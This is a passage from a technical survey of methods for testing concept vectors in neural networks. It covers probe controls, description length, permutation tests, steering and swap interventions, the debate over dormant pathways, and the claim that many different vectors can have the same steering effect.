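*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis outperformed the control probes, with an average gain in AUC of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This rules out position as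 the full explanation, but not other properties that vary among activations at the same position.

### Description length

Accuracy doesn't reflect how much training a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, accounted for this effort by treating probing as data compression. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9.

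Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these labels, use it to encode the next block, and retrain after each block. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks.

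If Alice sends 1,000 yes-or-no labels in two blocks, the first 100 take 100 bits. If the probe trained on those 100 gives each of the remaining 900 labels a probability of 0.9, they take 137 bits, for a total of 237 instead of 1,000. If a probe needed 800 examples before it learned anything, Alice would have to send at least 800 bits, even if the probe predicted every later label perfectly.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the random tags were much harder to learn. They then tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was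 shorter for the real tags in all ten.

A second version of the method also counts the bits needed to send the probe, and removes units that take more bits to send than they save. For a probe trained on ELMo's first layer, it reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units with real tags, and to 272 and 260 with random ones.

Description length also needs a baseline that reflects how rare the concept is. When 1% of 10,000 labels are positive, a code based only on this percentage needs about 808 bits, while a code that uses one bit per label needs 10,000. That is a twelvefold compression without using the activations. A correlated property can also produce a short code. For example, if the activations clearly represent input length, a probe can learn it as easily as "animal".

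### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

A probe can read some information from activations even if the layers that produced them were never trained. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Probes for parts of speech reached 91.3% accuracy on the word vectors alone, 95.7% on the random layers and 97.8% on the first trained layer. The random layers gave about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors because they still mix in information about neighbouring words.

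Voita and Titov argue that description length shows the benefit of training more clearly than accuracy does. The description length was 294 kilobits for the random layers and 192 for the trained one, a ratio of 1.5. But the error rates were 4.3% and 2.2%, a ratio of almost 2. Accuracy seems to show the benefit less clearly partly because they compare percentages near 100 (95.7% and 97.8%) instead of error rates.

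A permutation test asks whether the labels have any relation to the activations. The analyst shuffles the labels many times, repeats the whole procedure each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/101, just under 0.01.

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) applied such a test to sentence vectors in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. Each sentence had labels for three or four of 47 concepts, such as "location" and "genre". They estimated one vector per concept, so that the sum of a sentence's concept vectors approximated the sentence's vector. Then they predicted the average vector for a combination of concepts that they had left out. For the sentence model SBERT, the predictions had an average cosine of 0.78 with the true vectors,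 against 0.49 with shuffled labels. For Llama the figures were 0.94 and 0.82, so its cosine was higher but its advantage over shuffled labels was smaller.

An untrained BERT, an earlier language model, had the highest cosine, 0.9884, but shuffled labels gave 0.9882. Its sentence vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, so any prediction had a high cosine. After 20,000 training steps, the cosine fell to 0.88, but the cosine with shuffled labels fell further, to 0.77. Guo and colleagues conclude that the additive structure emerges from training.

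Another of their measures complicates this conclusion. The true vector was among the five nearest to the prediction 44% of the time before training and 48% after two million steps. They don't give the rate for shuffled labels in these networks, but it was only about 4% in SBERT. Untrained BERT probably already placed sentences with similar concepts near each other, perhaps because those sentences share words. Separating the effects of training from those of shared words requires both the untrained network and the shuffled labels.

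A small p-value also doesn't mean that a relation is strong. On 10,000 balanced examples, an accuracy of 51% is two standard deviations above chance. Lee and colleagues add that rejecting one random model of the data doesn't establish that a linear representation is the right alternative.

### When a low score reflects the wrong definition

A probe can also fail because the analyst defined the concept differently from how the network represents it. Linear probes on the Othello model did far better with "mine or yours" than with "black or white", although the two are equivalent once we know whose turn it is. On black's turn, for example, "mine" means black.

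Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if a stone belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Black stones are then at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white stones are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both colours have mean (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line can put more than three of the four points on the correct side, but two linear probes, one for black's turns and one for white's, would identify every stone's colour.

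A nonlinear probe could also identify the colours by multiplying the two entries. Its success would not show that the model multiplies them, since the probe may be doing so itself. A failed linear probe is therefore evidence against only one definition of the concept in one linear format. Analysts should try other definitions before concluding that the information is missing.

### Detecting 500 concepts

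Most of the experiments above used a few traditional labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection methods on a much wider range of concepts, 500 for each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The concepts came from descriptions of features in sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

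Each concept had 72 training texts that contained it and 72 that didn't. A language model wrote most of them. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For example, if the concept is the bank of a river, a hard negative might mention a savings bank. Each method scored every token in a text, and the highest token score was used as the text's score.

In AxBench, differences of means and similar supervised methods detected concepts best, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive. The autoencoders did poorly partly because of how their features were chosen. The standard approach detects a concept with the feature whose description supplied that concept. An alternative, SAE-A, uses the labelled training texts to choose the feature. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.755 for the standard approach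 and 0.911 for SAE-A at layer 20 of the smaller model. The autoencoder therefore often contained a much better detector than the feature with the matching description. The paper's own method, which divides activations into regions and picks one region per concept, reached 0.937.

*Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, but accepts that they detect known ones poorly. It cites AxBench and a comparison on 113 yes-or-no text tasks that used logistic regression on Gemma-2-2B's activations as the baseline. It attributes the poor detection to autoencoders learning to reconstruct activations rather than to detect the concept in question, as a probe does.

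An AUC of 0.937 may still be too low for finding rare concepts. If the scores for examples with and without the concept follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with this AUC reaches 90% recall at a false-alarm rate of 19%. If 1% of examples contain the concept, its precision would be about 5%.

Scoring a text by its highest token score also makes false alarms more likely on longer texts. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a text of 100 tokens triggers at least one about 10% of the time, and a text of 500 tokens about 39% of the time. A threshold chosen on short texts will therefore produce too many false alarms on long ones, and a test in which texts with the concept are longer will overstate the detector's accuracy.

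### When the data change

A probe can score worse on new data. In the earlier example, the probe that detected length scored 80% because animal sentences were usually long. If length and topic are unrelated in the new data, its score falls to 50%, and if animal sentences are usually short, it may score below chance.

The scores may also shift while the concept remains just as easy to detect. Suppose positive examples have an average score of 1 and negative ones −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0, accuracy on balanced data is 84%. If a new style of writing raises every score by 1, the false-alarm rate rises from 16% to 50% and accuracy falls to 74%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the ranking hasn't changed. An evaluation on new data should therefore include accuracy or F1 at the old threshold as well as AUC.

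In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) changed the network's own training data. They trained image classifiers on a tenth of the labelled photographs in ImageNet and probed them for "snake" and for transitions between fine and coarse texture. Then they removed up to 10,000 of the images that had contributed most to detecting each concept, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Probe accuracy did not change, so the concepts did not depend on a small set of special images.

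The test sets were small, with 170 images for snakes and only 20 for texture, so a drop of a few points could have gone unnoticed. The team fitted a new probe to each retrained network, so the result shows that the concept remained readable but leaves open whether a vector fitted before retraining would still work. The team had first tried probes trained on Broden, a separate collection of images with concept labels, but these did not generalise well to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

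## Changing the vector and watching the output

A probe with a perfect score shows that activations contain information about a concept, but the model may not use that information. In the two-entry network from the first section, a probe could read the sentence length without error, although the later layers didn't use it. Lee and colleagues therefore require an intervention to support any claim that the model uses information. The analyst changes the activation, keeps the input the same and observes the model's output.

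### A very small push

The mildest intervention moves the activation an infinitesimal distance along the vector. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed this test for image classifiers and called it TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", they train a linear classifier to separate pictures of striped things from random pictures, and take its weights, scaled to length 1, as the vector v. If f(h) is the network's score for "zebra" at activation h, the directional derivative

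S = ∇f(h)·v

gives the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves towards "striped". With a gradient of (3, −1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. If S is positive for 80 out of 100 pictures, the score is 0.8, however small the individual derivatives are.

Even a random set of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set of negative examples each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. They report that the results matched common sense in several cases, such as red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and huskies for dogsleds.

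This t-test is too lenient because all 500 runs share the same concept pictures. Suppose the "concept" is a random set of pictures, as large as each negative set, and v is the difference between the two sets' mean activations. Suppose the zebra score is a linear function of the activation. The derivative is then the same for every zebra picture, so each run has a TCAV score of 0 or 1. If the concept pictures happen to lie slightly towards "zebra", most runs score 1. Across random concept sets, the average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test counts nearly every average outside 0.45 to 0.55 as significant, so about 90% of meaningless concepts would pass. A safer test computes the average score for many random concept sets and checks whether the real concept's average lies outside their range.

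### Adding, removing and swapping

A derivative describes only tiny changes, and the effect of a larger one can differ. To make a larger change, an analyst can add the vector at a chosen strength α:

h′ = h + αv

This is steering. A second option is to remove the component of h along v, where v has length 1:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

Removing v from the activation makes v·h′ = 0, but zero is not always neutral. If animal sentences score 5 along v and other sentences score 3, zero is far from both. Setting the score to 4 instead is less likely to disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. Finding no effect after removal is also ambiguous. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) note in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model may also represent the feature elsewhere, or that normally inactive backup components may take over.

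The last option takes the concept's value from another input. Let h_b be the activation for the base input, whose output the analyst observes, and h_s the activation for a source input. The swap is

h′ = R⊤[(I − Π)Rh_b + ΠRh_s]

R rotates the space so that the subspace under test occupies the first k coordinates. Π keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and R⊤ rotates the result back. For example, take

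R = [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]]

with k = 1, h_b = (5, 0) and h_s = (0, 5). The rotated activations are (3, −4) and (4, 3). Swapping the first coordinate gives (4, −4), which rotates back to (5.6, 0.8). With a single direction v, the formula reduces to h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

A swap uses a value along v that the model produces for some input, whereas steering can push the activation far beyond any normal value. However, there may still be no input that produces the swapped value together with the rest of h_b. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn the rotation R whose swaps best produce the desired outputs.

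### What should change and what should stay the same

Testing a concept vector requires checking that adding it changes the target concept and leaves independent concepts unchanged. Park, Choe and Veitch proved that a vector must meet both conditions if it represents a concept in the intervention sense, one of their three meanings of linear representation. For example, adding more of the gender vector to a last-layer activation must keep raising the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king", or those for any other concept that can vary independently of gender.

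They tested this on LLaMA-2 with texts such as "Long live the", raising α from 0 to 0.4. The gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" with little effect on capitalisation. The capitalisation vector changed capitalisation but had little effect on how likely "queen" was relative to "king". A French-to-Spanish vector, which should affect neither, served as a control.

In the paper's list of the most likely next words, "Queen" ranked above "queen" before steering but below it at α = 0.2. Under the theory, the gender vector should leave the odds between them unchanged. The shift may be small, but a ranking doesn't show how close the two probabilities were, so off-target changes need a numerical score.

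### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, score both parts with probes that they train separately from the intervention. Their test sentences resemble "The boy with the keys … the door", where BERT must fill the gap with "locks" or "lock". The target is the number of the subject, "boy", and the off-target property is the number of "keys". After an edit, one probe reads each property from the altered activation:

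completeness = 1 − TV(after, goal)

selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

TV is the total variation distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no property, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". The divisor m is the largest shift possible from the starting point.

If an edit is meant to make a singular subject plural, and the first probe then gives "plural" a probability of 90%, completeness is 0.9. If the second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 80% to 60%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability, as Canby and colleagues define it, is the harmonic mean of the two scores, here 0.82. Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for an unrelated measure that compares real labels with random ones.

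The best edit at BERT's last layer, which moved activations across the boundary between singular and plural, had a completeness of 1.00, a selectivity of 0.72 and a reliability of 0.83. Erasing number with the same kind of classifiers had a completeness of only 0.33 and a reliability of 0.46. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure is flawed for such properties, because no English sentence has a subject without number. The probes had also not been trained on activations without number, and a perfect score for erasure required them to output exactly 50/50 for singular and plural.

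Linear edits were the most reliable only in the last three of BERT's twelve layers. Nonlinear edits did better in the first nine, so a method that succeeds at the last layer may not succeed at earlier ones. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to LLaMA-3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and reports perfect completeness for its own method on both.

Completeness and selectivity describe the edited activation, so showing that the model uses the concept also requires checking its output. Without the edit, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. For most strengths of the boundary-crossing edit, its accuracy fell almost to zero, which is good evidence that BERT uses what the edit changed.

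### Cause and isolation

The RAVEL benchmark scores the output directly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, look for the parts of an activation that represent single attributes of cities, verbs, Nobel laureates and other things. To test a subspace for "continent", they run Llama2-7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and swap in that subspace's value from a text about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". With the same swap, "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". Their scores are

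Cause = share of target prompts on which the answer changes to the source's value

Iso = share of other prompts on which the answer stays the same, averaged over attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

On cities and other items left out of training, the best method, a version of DAS trained on both goals at once, scored 60.1%. Ordinary DAS scored 56.5%, sparse autoencoders 48.6%, and swapping the entire activation 40.5%.

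The baseline for these percentages is about 50%, which is the score for leaving the activation unchanged. Huang and colleagues mostly use prompts that the model answers correctly, so making no change gives an Iso of 1 and a Cause near 0. The sparse autoencoders score about the same as this baseline. The harmonic mean of Iso and Cause avoids this problem because it is near zero whenever either part is.

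An invented test of an animal vector shows the difference. Each entry in the first four rows is the number of prompts, out of 100, with the stated result:

| | No change | Random vector of equal length | Animal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word is an animal | 3 | 5 | 80 |
| Language stays the same | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Singular or plural stays the same | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Politeness stays the same | 100 | 96 | 40 |
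| Cause | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Isolation | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Average of the two | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The isolation score of 0.75 is the average of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40. The average alone doesn't show that the vector changes politeness on most prompts, so analysts should also report the worst off-target result. If the analysts had tested only language and number, isolation would have been 0.93.

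Some attributes in RAVEL are hard to separate with any method. When DAS changed a city's continent, its time zone also changed in 62% of cases. Training on both goals removed most such effects, but country remained entangled with language, and latitude with longitude. The vectors may not be at fault, because a model that works out a city's language from its country should answer "Japanese" once the country becomes Japan. Park, Choe and Veitch's criterion covers only concepts that can vary freely, while RAVEL's isolation score also penalises changes that follow logically from the intended one.

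### Steering longer texts

Concepts such as "honesty" rarely show up in a single next word. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues steered Gemma 2 while it answered ordinary instructions, using the same 500 concepts per layer as in their detection tests. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes the score 0, and ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. For each concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half.

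| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A direction that detects a concept well is not necessarily a good steering vector. Linear probes detected concepts about as well as differences of means but steered less than half as well, which fits the earlier distinction between directions for reading a concept and directions for writing it. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled texts greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

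Prompting beat steering, but this is weak evidence about whether a vector represents a concept. Developers train these models to follow instructions, as *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) points out. A vector may also score low because it fails to add the concept, or because it adds the concept but ruins the answer. In AxBench, stronger steering consistently made models worse at following the instruction. At earlier layers, the concept first became more prominent as steering strength increased, then less prominent.

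Jørgensen and Hansen also show that autoencoder features can steer much better than AxBench suggested. They matched features to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the strength for each feature separately. Their features came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though not to prompting. But they first filtered for features likely to affect the output and then kept at most the fifty best matches between features and tags, so the result doesn't show that an autoencoder has a feature that steers well for every concept an analyst might name.

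### Prompts that move the wrong way

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama2-7B on 36 sets of questions about behaviours and attitudes. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. For every question, they computed the score of the matching answer minus the score of the other, with and without steering:

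Δ = (s₊ − s₋) with steering − (s₊ − s₋) without steering

The average Δ was positive for all seven prompt formats used to compute the vectors, but Δ was negative for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the data set. If two thirds of the questions move by +1.5 and one third by −0.6, the average is +0.8, even though steering makes the desired answer less likely for a third of the questions.

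Steering worked best where the differences between matching and non-matching activations pointed the same way from question to question, and where the two groups overlapped little along the vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a model does not represent the behaviour by one coherent direction. Sampling noise is not the main reason for this unreliability, since vectors computed from different samples of 200 or more training examples had a cosine above 0.99 with each other. The evidence comes from a single model and multiple-choice questions.

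A vector can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a vector meant to represent honesty only raises the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". If "Yes" is the honest answer to 70% of the questions, the vector shifts the model toward the honest answer on those questions and away from it on the other 30%. On a test set split evenly between honest "Yes" and "No" answers, it would shift the model toward the honest answer only half the time. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) warns of this kind of failure, in which a vector works only because of spurious features, such as the prompt template, and does not correspond to the intended concept.

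### Meanings nobody intended

Even a vector that reliably produces the intended behaviour may represent something broader or different. In one experiment, researchers computed a vector by subtracting the average activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, for normal answers from those for "evil" answers. Adding this vector produced answers that a language model rated 93 out of 100 for evil. The researchers then prompted the model, without steering, for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". The activations for these answers lay about as far along the vector as those for the steered answers, but their evil rating was only 19. "Dread" therefore describes the vector at least as well as "evil" does.

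A vector for sycophancy gave a similar result. Answers that were "warm but not sycophantic" also lay far along it, though they were rated 55 for sycophancy, compared with 89 for steered answers. The evidence covers only one model and a few traits, and the prompt for dreadful answers was more detailed than the prompts used to create the original vector. However, an equally detailed prompt for "evil but not dreadful" answers still separated them from normal answers along that vector slightly less than the dreadful prompt did.

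The same problem appears in image models. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the vector partly represented suits and ties. Steering with that vector and checking only whether the output looks more like a CEO wouldn't reveal this. The off-target tests need to include concepts that are likely to occur with the target, such as dread for "evil" and formal clothing for "CEO".

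### Dormant pathways

A swap can give exactly the right output without changing anything that the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Normally, the third unit alone determines the output. The first also contains x but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

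With x = 1 as the base input and x = 5 as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along (0, 0, 1) changes the base to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5, as it should. A swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output to 5. The projections on v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so this swap adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) and changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). But the third unit still has its old value of 1, and the extra 4 in the output comes from the second unit, which is never active in a normal run.

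The direction v combines a disconnected unit, whose value differs between the inputs, with a dormant unit, which can affect the output. The output stays at 1 when either unit is swapped alone or both are swapped completely, and changes only when the swap is along the diagonal between them.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen in language models, particularly in MLP layers, which expand an activation into a much larger set of hidden units and then compress it again. In the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the compression goes from 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the result. Activations along these directions can still differ between inputs, so DAS has many disconnected parts it can combine with dormant ones.

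For a real example, they used sentences in which two people, such as Mary and John, go to a shop and John then hands something to the other. GPT-2 should complete the sentence with "Mary". DAS found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its results to. Further experiments on the mechanism supported this second direction, so they do not reject subspace swaps in general.

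Makelov and colleagues test for illusions by splitting v into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that affects their output, then repeating the swap with only the second part. If most of the effect disappears, they call the direction illusory.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that this test also rejects correct directions. In the copying network, the obviously correct direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an ignored part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a read part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using only the read part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which loses 80% of the effect. Wu and colleagues argue that real representations will usually extend into directions that later weights ignore, because nothing in the network prevents inputs from varying along those directions.

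The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the read part, which is only 0.45, whereas the swap formula requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling the read part to length 1 restores the full output of 5, contrary to the prediction in the reply that rescaling would increase the loss. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because a network with one output reads only one direction. The copying network therefore can't be used to show that the test separates good directions from bad ones.

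Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Swaps in the MLP layers produced the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, while GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work on another model, they report success rates of around 85%. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much swaps changed the difference between the two names' scores. That change can be large even when the more likely name stays the same.

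The two sides still disagree about what a successful swap reveals. Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider such directions a real feature of distributed representations, and reject the word "illusion". Makelov and colleagues allow that a layer could contain two representations that normally cancel each other out, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a pair. If faithfulness means matching what the model uses, the diagonal direction in the copying network is not faithful, because its effect depends on a unit that is otherwise always 0. It remains hard to tell whether a given direction in a large model is unfaithful in this way, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance.

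### Controls for an intervention

The first comparison is between the model's answers to the same prompts with and without steering, because the model may express the concept anyway. If 60% of answers are polite without steering and 65% are polite with it, the vector adds 5 percentage points.

Adding a random vector of equal length shows how much of the effect any change of that size would produce. This is a weak control at the last layer, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector's cosine with the difference between two token vectors is typically about 1/64, so adding it barely changes the tokens' relative odds. The control is more useful at middle layers, where later computation can amplify a random change. Two stricter controls are a vector for an unrelated concept and a difference of means computed from shuffled labels, both scaled to the same length.

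A dose-response curve shows the effect at several strengths, including negative ones. At the last layer, the theory predicts a straight line for the log odds of "queen" against "king", so doubling α should double the change, and a negative α should make "king" more likely. Longer texts have no such simple prediction, and the curve is hard to interpret without a measure of fluency:

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
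|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention animals | 3% | 20% | 55% | 80% | 60% |
| Fluent answers | 98% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 25% |

In this invented case, strength 4 produces the most mentions of animals, but strength 2 may be the better test of the vector because the text is still almost intact. At strength 8, a judge that checks only for animal words would still measure a large effect, even though most answers are no longer fluent. The analyst should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, including how much each off-target concept changes at the same strength.

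If a swap along one direction changes the output, the analyst should also swap the whole component that contains that direction. In the copying network, a swap along the diagonal between the first two units changed the output, but swapping both units completely did not. That mismatch is a reason to suspect a dormant pathway.

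## Why several different vectors can pass the same test

In the copying network, which had three hidden units, swaps along two different directions gave the same output, although the network normally used only one of them. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions, so many more vectors might pass the same steering test. The number depends on which changes to an activation don't affect the output.

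### The null-space argument

Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in an activation into the resulting change in the model's output scores. It has one row for each token and one column for each entry of the activation. Adding a small vector v changes the scores by about Jv. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to a first approximation. The vectors that J turns into zero form its null space.

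Suppose an activation has three entries and the model scores two tokens:

J = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]]

v = (2, 1, 0)

v₀ = (1, 1, −1)

Here Jv = (2, 1) and Jv₀ = (0, 0). The vector v + v₀ = (3, 2, −1) therefore also changes the scores by (2, 1), and so does v − 2v₀ = (0, −1, 2). This last vector is as long as v, but its cosine with v is −0.2, so you could not infer from the angle that the two have the same effect on the scores.

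Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that infinitely many vectors are equivalent to any given steering vector. Their proof works only if the null space of J contains more than the zero vector, which means J's rank must be lower than the number of dimensions. This has to be true in the example because J has more columns than rows. In a language model, J has more rows than columns, with tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand dimensions, so its shape doesn't guarantee a lower rank. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the *effective* rank is often lower, but effective rank leaves out directions with small but nonzero effects.

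J also differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose a second prompt has

J₂ = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1]]

Then J₂v = (2, 1) but J₂(v + v₀) = (3, 1), so the second prompt distinguishes the two vectors. Two vectors are equivalent on all prompts only if their difference lies in every prompt's null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the null spaces to overlap because the model's weights determine them, in which case more prompts wouldn't help. This is true for an entry that no later layer uses, such as the sentence length in the two-entry network. Whether a trained model has many such directions has to be measured.

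They estimated the size of the null space from activations on 200 prompts by counting the directions along which the activations varied noticeably. At the middle layer, they found 59 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 127 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. By their formula, the null space therefore fills 98.6% and 93.8% of the dimensions. The published figures of 94.1% and 87.3% match the results of dividing the number of directions by 1,000 instead of by the number of dimensions.

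The choice of what to measure is a bigger problem than the slip. If each prompt contributes one activation, the activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would count as null regardless of how later layers use them. A direction along which activations never vary can still affect the output, as the dormant unit in the copying network did. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two null spaces coincide.

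### Did the extra vectors really make no difference?

Their main experiment used both models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 pairs of prompts to get v. Then they drew random vectors v⊥ at right angles to v, steered with v and with v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts, and had classifiers rate how strongly each answer showed the trait. They measured the gap between the two sets of ratings with Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Over ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both under 0.2 and so negligible by convention.

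These random vectors were perpendicular to v, but they did not come from the null space of J. In the three-entry example, (1, −2, 0) is perpendicular to v but lies outside the null space, because it changes the scores by (1, −2).

The v⊥ vectors were also short. Each had length 1, while v was an unnormalized difference of activations. If v had length 10, then v + v⊥ would have a cosine of 0.995 with v, and the experiment would have compared two nearly identical vectors.

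A further experiment did match the lengths, and measured how far the output scores moved. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by 43.7 from the unsteered model, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 40.9. A vector in the null space would not have moved them. Across the five traits, the perpendicular vector's effect was 85 to 105% as large as v's in Qwen and 54 to 84% as large in Llama.

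Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret the same data as support for equivalence. They divide the distance between the outputs for v and v + v⊥ by the distance between the outputs for v and for a random vector alone, and get ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v with a random vector removes one effect and adds another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the resulting distance is √2 times as large as when only one is added, which gives a ratio of 0.71. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73, which is what we would expect if perpendicular vectors affected the output as much as v.

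They also offer a more plausible explanation. A random vector may change many scores without pushing them consistently towards, say, politeness, so the politeness rating stays the same. But the outputs would still differ, so a test that uses more than one rating could distinguish the vectors.

The comparison between extraction methods has a different weakness. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a second vector, the first principal component of the activations from the same prompt pairs. Its cosine with v ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet the two vectors' effects on the ratings differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. The cosine of −0.54 came from sentiment in Llama, where d was 0.19. If only the component along v affected sentiment, the second vector should have pushed sentiment in the opposite direction at about half the strength. Either the part of the second vector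 perpendicular to v had a strong effect, or neither vector had much effect.

The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the comparison lacks an unsteered model, and two vectors that do nothing would also give matching results. For the trait ratings, the unsteered model appears only as the zero point on the curves for v and v + v⊥. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) includes the missing baselines in an experiment on truthfulness. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 25.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly without steering, 25.8% with a random direction, 27.0% with the weights of a probe and 28.8% with an average difference. The probe's weights and the random direction are only 1.2 points apart, but the unsteered score shows that the random direction had almost no effect.

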